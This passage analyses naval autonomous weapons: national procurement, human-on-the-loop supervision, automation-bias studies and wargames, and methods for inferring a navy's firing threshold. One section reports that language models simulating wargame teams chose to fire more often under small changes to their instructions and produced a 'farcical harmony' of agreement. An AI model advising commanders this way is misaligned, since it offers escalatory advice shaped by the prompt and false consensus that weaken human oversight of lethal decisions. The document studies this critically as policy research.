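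The third decision was Hegseth's order in May 2025 to cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing from 94 people to 46. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Major weapons programmes still need the office's report before full production, and Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic trials of autonomous weapons. But the order leaves fewer people to attend trials, question a service's data and notice when a test has avoided the hard cases.

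ExecutiveGov reports that the Navy's fleet of small uncrewed surface vessels grew from four to hundreds during 2025. With half its staff and more vessels to check, the office will have to leave more of that work to the services that want to buy the vessels. This increases the chance that a fault goes unnoticed, whether or not anyone decided to accept more wrong engagements.

### Australia, Britain and South Korea

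Australia has placed the largest comparable order for armed submersibles. In September 2025 its government committed A$1.7 billion over five years to dozens of Ghost Sharks, large uncrewed underwater vehicles built by Anduril. Ministers said the vessels would gather intelligence and carry out strikes.

The strike role matters because a submerged Ghost Shark would have to come near the surface to request permission to fire, which might reveal its position. Australia has published no requirement on whether it needs that permission. The order leaves open whether the government will send it against a fixed target that people have chosen, use it only when it can communicate, or let its software choose the target.

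Britain has announced more than it has bought. Its 2025 defence review called for a "hybrid navy" of crewed and uncrewed vessels, and that September the head of the Royal Navy said he wanted uncrewed escorts sailing beside its warships within two years. Its largest uncrewed submarine, the 12 m Excalibur, is for experiments. If an uncrewed escort uses AI to select targets, JSP 936 would require the project team to state where a person is involved and who is accountable. The ministry should therefore have this in writing before such a ship enters service, but outsiders may not be able to see it.

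In 2024 South Korea chose a company to develop uncrewed surface vessels for patrol and surveillance, and it plans armed ones later. It also has an unusually clear shortage of recruits. The number of young men has fallen, and by 2025 its armed forces had shrunk by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000. A navy short of recruits would want vessels without crews even if it insisted that a person approve every shot.

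### What China's hulls and tenders can show

China showed a 58 m uncrewed surface vessel at the Zhuhai air show in 2024 and two types of large uncrewed submarine at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. It has published no requirement for any of them, so foreign analysts depend on photographs, satellite images and tenders (public invitations to supply equipment).

Observers can infer a fair amount from a vessel's hull. Its length limits how much fuel or battery capacity it can hold, and so roughly how far it can go. Missile hatches and torpedo tubes indicate weapons, though a vessel shown on a trailer may be a mock-up. The lack of a bridge suggests that nobody will steer from aboard, and a satellite dome suggests that the owners want to communicate with the vessel at least some of the time. A vessel that stays moored at a pier for months is probably still in trials.

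Tenders name buyers and delivery dates, and sometimes give technical details. A tender for underwater modems would suggest that engineers want to communicate with submerged vessels, and one for software that recognises ships from sonar, that they want the vessel to classify the ships it detects itself. But either purchase could be for research that never reaches the fleet, and the Chinese military keeps its sensitive purchases off public websites.

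None of this shows who can release a weapon or what the vessel does after losing contact. The same dome can carry a firing order, a cancellation or only a position report. In the 2010 trial, a Chinese underwater drone found and torpedoed a target by itself, so Chinese researchers were willing to test unsupervised fire, but the navy may not have put the same software in the submarines it paraded 15 years later.

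### From an empty hull to unsupervised fire

Some critics infer from these purchases that navies have accepted unsupervised fire. They reason that an enemy will jam the links to these armed, uncrewed vessels. Because a navy wouldn't spend billions on vessels that stop working when jammed, they conclude that it must expect the software to fire.

The point about jamming is good, and the American requirements allow for lost contact. The argument's last step is weaker, because a vessel out of contact can still scout, carry supplies, act as a decoy or wait for orders. A missile vessel may also be worth buying even if it can launch only when a nearby warship has a clear radio path to it, which is how Gassler and Trinque describe the Navy's plan. They don't explain what happens if that warship sinks.

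Cost is a large part of why the US Navy is buying uncrewed vessels. It expects to spend about $6.2 billion on roughly 70 medium uncrewed vessels, or around $89 million each, including about five years of operating costs. In 2023 it expected each large uncrewed vessel to cost between $241 million and $315 million for the purchase alone, the Congressional Research Service reports. Leaving out bunks, kitchens and air conditioning for a crew saves money.

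Safety is another reason, because a navy can send an uncrewed vessel into a minefield or within range of coastal missiles without risking sailors. Gassler and Trinque write that medium vessels can take on a "higher Acceptable Level of Risk" than the new frigate. They almost certainly mean the risk of losing the vessel, not of engaging the wrong target, because they are explaining which missions need a crewed ship.

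Crew shortages are a better explanation for South Korea than for the United States, where Trinque stressed that uncrewed vessels also need trained sailors. Some purchases have little to do with weapons. Fabey reports in *US Navy intends to release a MUSV request for prototype proposal* that the US Navy's next marketplace request was for high-capacity vessels to support logistics.

Navies could buy the same hull to control remotely, to carry cargo cheaply or to let software fire its weapons, but their other purchases should differ. A navy that wants remote control would pay for backup links and a launcher that locks when they fail. One that wants software to fire would pay for sensors good enough to identify ships without human help, and for long trials among neutral ships. Contracts for payloads and control stations are therefore better evidence of what a navy intends than the number of hulls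 it buys, but navies publish less about them.

Orca, the American uncrewed submarine, comes closest to supporting the critics. The Navy plans to buy 16 by 2031, according to ExecutiveGov, and one of their intended jobs is to lay Hammerhead mines in secret. These mines may release their torpedoes long after the Orca has left. By buying the two together, the Navy has accepted that a weapon will fire with nobody watching, but it had already accepted this with the older CAPTOR mine. The main change with Orca is that an uncrewed vessel lays the mine.

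## What experiments, wargames and surveys show

A navy that keeps a human on the loop assumes that this person will notice a wrong shot in time to stop it. Inquiries can't test that assumption well because each one covers a single incident. Researchers can give hundreds of people the same simulated radar contacts and the same bad advice, and count how many make the wrong decision. But their subjects are often civilians or students at ordinary computers, and they are in no danger.

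### How much one person can supervise

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which worked on clearer displays and training for watch teams. Both help the crew understand a contact before anyone decides to fire, but they can't give an operator more time once an automatic weapon has launched.

The engineer Mary Cummings studied how people supervise several simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. The missiles steered themselves, and the operator stepped in when the plan had to change. Operators performed worse when each had too many missiles to supervise, because several could need attention at once.

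The same problem affects a veto. A rough estimate of how many shots one person can check is:

shots checked = (time until impact − time to notice) ÷ time per check

Suppose a ship's automatic defences fire at four tracks together and the interceptors take 17 seconds to arrive, as in the earlier example of a returning jet. An operator who needs 3 seconds to notice and 5 seconds for each check can finish only two checks. If one of the four targets is friendly, he has an even chance of reaching it in time, and he must then recognise the mistake and act. The times are assumptions, but they show why displays matter. A display that cut each check to 2.5 seconds would let him look at all four.

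Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, argue that such an operator is in a poor position even with a single track. Frizell works for BMT, a defence consultancy, and the paper reasons from engineering principles without reporting an experiment. It adapts a scale that carmakers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | Who is in control | What the operator does |
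|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator | Does the task, with alerts and information from the machine |
| 1 | Operator | Leaves minor parts of the task to the machine |
| 2 | Operator | Leaves large parts of the task to the machine |
| 3 | Machine | Watches and steps in when needed |
| 4 | Machine, in selected conditions | Takes over when those conditions end |
| 5 | Machine, everywhere | Nothing |

A human on the loop is at level 3. Frizell and Weir think designers should avoid this level because people are bad at watching a repetitive process for long periods, and because the machine tends to fail suddenly and in the hardest situations. The operator then has to perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next, without having followed events from the start. He may be out of practice too, since the machine normally does the job.

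Level 4 works better on a road than at sea. A car can warn its driver that the motorway is about to end, and pull over if he isn't ready. On a warship, the crew may have to take over because a missile has just damaged the system, so Frizell and Weir would avoid level 4 too. They also warn that a navy can create level 3 by accident when it cuts crew. If it automates two sailors' jobs and has one person monitor both, nobody may notice that this person now has a task people do badly.

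Their advice is hard to follow in ship self-defence. Level 2 keeps the operator engaged, but a supersonic missile may leave him too little time to do his part, and level 5 removes him altogether. As a compromise, van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. For a ship, that could mean choosing, before an attack, a narrow sector for automatic fire and leaving the operator one simple action, such as holding all fire when a friendly aircraft enters that sector.

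### Nine thousand civilians and an enemy aircraft

A person with more time can still make the wrong decision by trusting the machine too much (automation bias) or by rejecting its advice despite evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how far people let an AI change their minds. The sample was 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Horowitz also directed the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09.

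Participants did five practice rounds with no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of the ten rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the teammate either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

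People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. In the statistical model, they changed their answer after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern holds aboard ship, a short introductory course could leave a sailor more inclined to follow the software than no course at all.

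These percentages count every change of answer, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. They measure the AI's influence rather than automation bias, because they don't separate people who corrected a mistake from people who gave up a right answer.

Civilians are also a weak substitute for watch officers. Horowitz and Kahn defend using them by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. But the civilians averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, or 53 per cent, when guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50 per cent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so their reliance on the AI differs from the mistake of a trained operator who follows a machine against clear evidence. The civilians also had no ship to lose, no captain to answer to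 and no other sailors who might contradict the AI.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The figures below on advice cover the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

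| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which the person switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds that the researchers counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for a navy, because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. By this measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to be misled. That result undermines the earlier argument that the public can fairly stand in for the people who would do the job.

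The aversion figures are probably much too high. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 516. Their paper says they looked at advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but that would have left only about half as many rounds. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, so a cadet who sensibly kept a right answer would be counted as averse to algorithms. This may be the main source of the claim that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

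The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as good judgement, since a tested system deserves more trust. But in the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets trusted the description, which is reasonable only if the organisation that provides it is honest and competent. A navy that cuts its testing but still describes its software as tested would mislead the officers who pay most attention to these descriptions.

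It is unclear how much of the difference between cadets and civilians comes from military training. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and came from nine countries. The cadets were better at the task, and 59 per cent of them studied science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the test, and those who did earned a small bonus in a course. They were also army students, not yet officers, so their results are weak evidence of how an experienced naval watch team would behave.

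It also matters whether people decide before or after seeing the machine's answer. Everyone in the experiment had to answer first, but an officer supervising automatic fire sees the machine's decision first and may never form his own. A navy could copy the experiment when it has time, by having an analyst classify a vessel before seeing the software's classification, but a sea-skimming missile arrives too fast for this.

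Automation bias may be worse with machines that are nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The AI in these experiments was wrong half the time, so participants had some chance to become suspicious. A crew whose combat management system has been right for months has much less reason to check it.

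The test also leaves out errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. At sea, that error would lead to a missed engagement.

### Bias or orders?

An operator who approves bad recommendations may be following procedure. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from cases in which senior officers tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. They apply the distinction to Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they consider it likely that the early accounts of approvals within seconds were wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

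This changes who should answer for a mistake. If a naval analyst ignores a clear sign that a target is a ferry, an investigator can fairly look at his conduct and training. If an order tells him to approve anything the software rates above 80 per cent, the officer who chose that threshold has already accepted some wrong engagements, and retraining the analyst won't reduce them.

The problem grows with the speed of targeting software. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war against Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes, when it had once taken hours or days. The extra speed could give a commander more time to check each target or more targets to approve.

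They also use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official inquiry doesn't support this, because Aegis couldn't identify an aircraft's type and so gave the crew no correct identification to reject.

### What future officers say about AI

The same researchers asked participants whether they agreed with general statements about AI. The table gives the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

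| Statement | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial uses | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than people | −6.9 | +26.6 |

Cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than civilians were. The cadets saw it as a useful tool that makes mistakes. This fits surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, reported by Kahn and colleagues, in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how the forces should use and oversee it.

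None of the statements mentions weapons, so the answers don't show whether these cadets would let a ship fire automatically. An officer can want AI in daily life and still refuse to switch a gun to automatic. The Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed had practical reasons for distrusting their particular system. A survey about a particular weapon, its error rate and the threat it faced would be much more informative than one about AI in general.

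These answers also cannot be used to rank navies. The cadets are all American, and Horowitz and Kahn report the civilians' attitudes for all nine countries combined. Even separate national figures would have to be interpreted carefully, because a Chinese or Russian officer may be less free than an American one to criticise official policy in a questionnaire.

### An automatic defence in a crisis with China

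Researchers use wargames to study what happens after someone delegates a decision. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame played by 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds. Working in 48 teams, they advised the US president during an imaginary crisis near Taiwan in 2026.

In the scenario, small Chinese militia vessels are crowding an American carrier group and have fired light weapons at a helicopter. The group's commander wants to use a new AI system that links the defences of all the group's ships, sorts friend from foe and chooses targets. The system can fire automatically or wait for a person to decide, and according to the briefing, automatic fire makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat. Teams could recommend automatic fire, AI targeting with a human decision to fire, full human control, or various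 orders to hold fire.

The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others 95 to 99 per cent. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations. This is worrying, because among 100 contacts the less accurate system would misjudge 15 to 30 and the more accurate one 1 to 5.

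But the game was too small to rule out a real effect. There were about 24 teams at each level of accuracy. If 12 teams in one group had chosen automatic fire, about 19 or 20 in the other would have had to choose it for the difference to be statistically significant. Everyone also heard in the briefing that existing defences couldn't respond quickly enough, which weakened the case for human control before the discussion began.

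The game can't show that delegation causes escalation, because the president uses the system in the second half whether the team insisted on human control or recommended automatic fire. In both cases, a destroyer fires on militia vessels and kills Chinese fishermen. The teams did respond to China's behaviour, which varied between seeking calm and moving to take control of the seas around Taiwan.

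Of the teams that chose aggressive options in the first half, 94 per cent did so again in the second, against 65 per cent of teams that began with de-escalatory ones. This is weak evidence about automatic weapons, because the researchers classed automatic fire, human approval and full human control all as aggressive. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

The players also had limits. A Hoover Institution (2023) briefing, apparently written for this game, tells participants that it may be their first wargame and asks them to set aside rivalry between the armed services, which real officials would bring to a crisis.

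### How language models played it

Lamparth and colleagues then used three language models (GPT-3.5, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and GPT-4o from 2024) to simulate teams playing the same game. All three are now several generations old, so the results can't show how a current model would behave.

The models' overall choices resembled the experts', but many individual choices differed. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did; the figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 ordered fire at the Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either newer model, while the newer models tended to let the AI choose targets and a person fire.

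Small changes in the instructions could have a large effect. When the researchers included the president's priorities (first to protect American lives, then to limit damage to the ships, then to avoid escalation), GPT-3.5 chose to fire at the Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often. GPT-4 didn't fire more often, though it became less likely to choose two of the orders to hold fire. A staff that tested its instructions on one model could therefore get different advice when it moved to the next version.

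Yet telling the models that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A commander who asked such a model to simulate a debate would meet little real challenge, so the debate would be a poor check on his mistakes.

These results concern software that advises on strategy. They don't show how a close-in gun with fixed rules would behave.

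### RAND's game around Japan

RAND, a US research institute, ran an earlier game in which both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. Its report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), concludes that the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, published a move-by-move account that makes the cause less clear.

In one wargame, China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. Japan and the United States held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. A Chinese AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans didn't understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

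In the wargame, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was sunk. China then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew. When the game ended, the Americans said they would next have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

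The worst turn in this account came when Japan and the United States judged China's behaviour unacceptable and decided to sink the submarine. Speed seems to have played little part in it. Two other features of autonomous systems mattered more. The Americans didn't understand why an AI had chosen its blockade, and attacks on uncrewed craft seemed less serious because nobody died, though they still provoked a lethal reply. The speed-driven incident that RAND mentions may have occurred in a part of the game that the foundation's summary leaves out.

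RAND reports that players also changed the settings of their automatic missile defences to signal resolve. An automatic mode is a poor signal because an opponent can't see the change and may learn of it only when the ship fires. A navy that used it this way would accept a higher risk of a wrong engagement to make a threat that the other side might not notice.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces are uncrewed, as on the Japanese and American side. It is more likely when machines make the decisions and the forces have crews, as on China's. But China was also trying to change the situation while its opponents were trying to preserve it, so China might have been the more aggressive side with any equipment.

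Human decisions also had a drawback in the game, because they left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves. A commander who cares most about keeping the initiative and one who cares most about avoiding war might draw opposite lessons from the game.

### Where the studies agree and clash

The laboratory work is fairly good evidence that people supervise worse as the task gets harder. Cummings's operators performed worse when they had too many missiles to handle. When Horowitz and Kahn hid more of the aircraft and cut the time, people became about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. The effect is modest, and some of the changes were improvements, but it means people rely more on a machine when they are least able to check it.

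The studies disagree about whether training can solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues are hopeful because the cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did. Frizell and Weir think that the job is badly designed, and that operators who rarely take control will lose the skills they learned in training. The West Point test can't settle this, because half of the cadets finished it within 12 minutes and they had to make a decision in every round. A sailor on watch may have nothing to decide for hours and then have only seconds to make a decision. To test whether training helps in those conditions, researchers would have to put trained crews on full-length watches, insert a few wrong automatic shots without warning, and count how many the crews cancelled.

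The wargames' results on delegation conflict, or at least can't be used to confirm each other. RAND let events develop freely but ran no matching game in which people made all the decisions. Lamparth and colleagues had many teams but imposed the same accident on all of them. A better study would let each team's choice of firing mode change the chance of an accident, and then compare how the crises ended. It would need far more than 48 teams, since most games would probably pass without an accident.

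## How an outsider could measure a navy's risk tolerance

Researchers running an experiment can count wrong answers because they know which aircraft were hostile. An outsider, such as a foreign analyst or a member of parliament, has much less information about how many wrong engagements a navy accepts. Navies keep their weapon settings secret, and no published policy specifies how sure an officer must be before firing. But a short formula shows what the outsider would need to find out.

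### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, F the cost of a wrong engagement and M the cost of a missed one. Holding fire costs pM on average, and firing costs (1 − p)F. Firing is therefore worthwhile when:

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

The firing threshold is F ÷ (F + M), where F is the harm a navy assigns to firing at a harmless contact and M is the harm it assigns to not firing at a hostile one. A navy with a high risk tolerance has a low threshold, so its crews fire at contacts that may well be harmless. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that the best rule for any yes-or-no decision of this kind is a threshold on the probability. Only the ratio of F to M matters, so multiplying both by ten leaves the threshold unchanged.

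Suppose that one contact in 100 in some stretch of water is an attacker, which makes the prior odds 1 to 99. A new contact then does something that is 50 times likelier from an attacker than from anyone else. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50, which gives 50 to 99, so p is 50 ÷ 149, or about 0.34. Two imaginary navies respond differently:

| | F | M | Threshold | Evidence needed in these waters | Decision at p = 0.34 |
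|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy A | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | More than 11 times likelier from an attacker | Fires |
| Navy B | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | More than 297 times likelier from an attacker | Holds fire |

About two in three contacts like this one would be harmless. Navy A fires anyway because it regards failing to engage an attacker as nine times worse than firing on a harmless contact.

In waters where one contact in ten is hostile, the same evidence raises p to about 0.85, and even navy B fires. Where only one in 1,000 is hostile, p stays below 0.05 and navy A holds fire. An analyst who compared only how often ships fired could therefore mistake a more dangerous location for greater risk tolerance.

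The formula leaves out the harm that waiting can cause and assumes that a shot at an attacker always works. A real navy also has several thresholds, since shooting down an airliner is far worse than shooting down a friendly drone, and a supersonic missile can do more damage than a small boat.

### What one shot reveals

If an outsider knew that navy A's crew put p at 0.34, the shot would set a limit on the navy's costs:

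F ÷ M ≤ p ÷ (1 − p), or about 0.51

The navy must regard a missed engagement as at least about twice as bad as a wrong one. Navy B's decision to hold fire sets an upper limit instead. But the outsider rarely knows what the crew believed, and a crew with a mistaken belief can look extremely tolerant of risk.

An outsider can misjudge a navy's risk tolerance by assuming that a crew knew its equipment was faulty. Suppose that attackers never answer an IFF challenge, and that friendly aircraft fail to answer once in 100 times if the equipment works. Silence is then 100 times likelier from an attacker. If 1 in 100 contacts is an attacker, a crew that hears no reply puts p, the probability that the contact is an attacker, at about 0.50 and fires. But if a fault unknown to the crew is hiding half of all friendly replies, silence is only twice as likely from an attacker, and the true p is about 0.02.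 An outsider who knew about the fault, but not that the crew was unaware of it, would conclude that the navy rates a missed engagement as about 50 times worse than a wrong one. The crew's own estimate implies only that it rated the two errors as about equally bad. USS Gettysburg's watch also thought that faulty identification equipment was working, so its shots are poor evidence of the US Navy's threshold.

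Laidlaw and Russell show that, under certain assumptions, an analyst can still infer how a decision-maker weighs different errors when the decision-maker ignores part of the evidence but chooses sensibly based on the rest. This is easier if the analyst knows which part was ignored. Their method also requires the analyst to know how often each kind of contact turns out to be hostile. A navy's intelligence staff might be able to estimate this, but a journalist could not.

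An analyst can estimate a navy's threshold for firing from its decisions about ambiguous contacts, including the ones that crews left alone. Clear-cut cases don't help, because any navy would shoot at an obvious missile and spare an obvious airliner. Most of the interceptions in the Red Sea were clear-cut, so they are of little use. If the share of contacts near the threshold halves, the analyst has to observe about twice as many decisions to estimate the threshold equally well.

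A captain who fires early may be more willing to accept wrong engagements, or he may think that waiting is dangerous. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses someone who keeps collecting observations until more evidence is no longer worth the delay. Its method requires decisions from several environments and the average penalty for waiting in each. For a navy, that would mean comparing ships in different waters. Even then, more than one set of preferences will almost always fit the observed behaviour, according to *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020).

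### Counting the right cases

The error rate should be the number of wrong engagements divided by the number of friendly or neutral tracks that a crew or its software assessed, because only those contacts can be engaged wrongly. The number of missiles shot down is a worse denominator because it depends mainly on how often the enemy attacks. If a ship shot down an airliner on a patrol where it shot down no missiles, the denominator would be zero and no error rate could be calculated.

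The error rate of the US Army's Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war depends heavily on the denominator. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, examined two incidents in which Patriots fired at coalition aircraft and killed three aircrew. The batteries also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so there were two wrong engagements and nine right ones. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gives one wrong engagement per 20,500 sorties. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions", which lowers the rate to around one in a million.

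None of these figures is quite right, because many sorties never came near a battery, and ten batteries tracking one jet with a broken transponder are not ten independent tests. Officials can also get the arithmetic wrong. According to Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer defending Patriot during the war compared the two shootdowns with 15,800 sorties and claimed 99.8 per cent success. The correct figure is 99.99 per cent, since a 99.8 per cent success rate would have meant about 32 aircraft shot down.

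Two of the Navy's roughly 380 shots in the Red Sea were wrong. An outsider can calculate that error rate, but not how often a harmless aircraft drew fire, because the Navy hasn't published how many harmless tracks its ships assessed.

To interpret a perfect patrol record, an outsider also needs to know how many harmless contacts the ship assessed. The upper limit on the error rate, about 3 ÷ n for an exercise without errors, applies to patrols as well. A ship that has correctly spared 3,000 harmless contacts could still have an error rate of one in 1,000. In a strait where it assesses 200 a day, that rate would mean a wrong shot every five days on average.

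Medical researchers use this rule when a drug trial finds no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that they should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Near misses that captains choose to report would be just as unreliable for estimating how often near misses happen.

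Even an exact rate of wrong engagements wouldn't measure risk tolerance by itself, because poor sensors also raise that rate. An outsider would also need to know how often the navy fails to fire on attackers. If one navy fires on more harmless contacts than another, but also on more of the attackers it faces, it probably has a lower threshold for firing. If it makes both errors more often, its equipment or training is probably worse, or its waters are more confusing.

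### Ranking the evidence

Since no navy publishes both rates, an outsider must use indirect evidence. The best evidence is hard to fake and lets the outsider tell a risk the navy chose from a mistake its crew made. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence on these two qualities combined, from most to least useful. The last column covers only what is publicly known.

| Evidence | How hard is it to fake? | Does it separate tolerance from error? | Which navies have made it public? |
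|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Very hard if someone outside the navy holds a seal | Yes, if they record what the crew saw | US, in part, after some accidents |
| Stopping rules in tests | Hard if published before the test | Yes, though the test may be too easy | None known |
| Loss-of-link settings | Easy, because software can change quickly | Yes, because people choose them before the mission | None known; the US has published only a general phrase |
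| Default modes | Easy | Partly | US, in older accounts; Israel, through the press |
| Changes after accidents | Hard when they cost money or capability | Partly | US, in part |
| Delegated authority | Easy on paper | Poorly | US and Australia, in outline |
| Discipline | Fairly hard, but easy to hide | Poorly | US, in some cases; Denmark, in one case; Israel, through the press |

Event logs come first because they can show what was on the crew's screens, which an outsider needs to know to estimate p. A stopping rule is useful because the organiser writes down a tolerance before knowing the result. If the rule is that three wrong engagements will end a trial, nobody can dismiss that number as an accident.

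People also choose loss-of-link settings and default modes before the confusion of battle. A default mode is weaker evidence because it doesn't reveal the threshold. An automatic gun with narrow limits might hit fewer friendly aircraft than a nervous officer with a firing key.

An outsider needs to separate changes after an accident that reduce mistakes from those that alter how much risk a force accepts. The Defense Science Board found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, which made the evidence available to operators less reliable. It also found that the army had trained operators to trust Patriot's automatic operation. That training suited a heavy missile attack, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Repairing the IFF equipment would reduce mistakes without changing the army's risk tolerance. Giving operators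 more control, as the board advised, would probably change that tolerance, because waiting for a person to decide risks missing an attacker.

The faults that officials leave unrepaired before an accident may reveal more about their risk tolerance. The board wrote that the IFF problem had shown up in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot had also targeted friendly aircraft twice in an evaluation in March 2000. An organisation that knows about a fault and keeps using the weapon has accepted some of the wrong engagements that follow. Its leaders may never have heard about the fault, however, so an outsider would have to find out who knew.

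Delegated authority ranks low because it shows who may fire but not how sure that person must be. Discipline ranks last because a navy may punish an officer for misjudging the evidence without changing its threshold for firing, or spare him for political reasons. China, Russia, Ukraine and Turkey haven't released any of the seven kinds of evidence in usable form, so an outsider can't rank their navies by risk tolerance.

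### Incidents-at-sea agreements for uncrewed vessels

Governments could publish more, or at least tell one another more. The best-known model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for close encounters between their ships and aircraft. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems in a report for CNAS (2021). *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes their argument that it would reduce "ambiguity about the extent of human intention" behind a machine's behaviour. Horowitz repeats the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) and suggests that it could build on American and Chinese talks about maritime incidents.

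The existing rules have a gap for uncrewed craft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it, and the drone crashed. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, dumping the fuel and flying in front of the drone would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Similar disputes are possible over underwater drones. A Chinese navy ship once seized an American research drone, and Huang's *China and US ‘need rules’ for underwater drone clashes* reports that analysts called for talks afterwards. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counted 60 programmes for uncrewed naval vessels in 17 countries and found that almost half of the vessels it reviewed could carry weapons.

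CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) proposes amending the American and Chinese agreements to cover such vessels, with standard signals and possibly zones that armed ones would stay out of. According to the paper, observers can see a vessel's position, movements, markings and some of its weapons, and can compare its broadcasts with their own sensor readings. They can't readily check whether a person or software is steering, or what rules of engagement programmers have given the vessel for an emergency. An agreement limited to what observers can check would make collisions less likely but leave the firing threshold secret.

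CNAS suggests a way for an uncrewed vessel to signal that its owner has lost control of it. If vessels used the signal honestly, other ships could watch what each one did next and gradually learn its loss-of-link settings. A navy would have a reason not to use it in wartime, since an enemy would learn from the signal that its jamming had worked.

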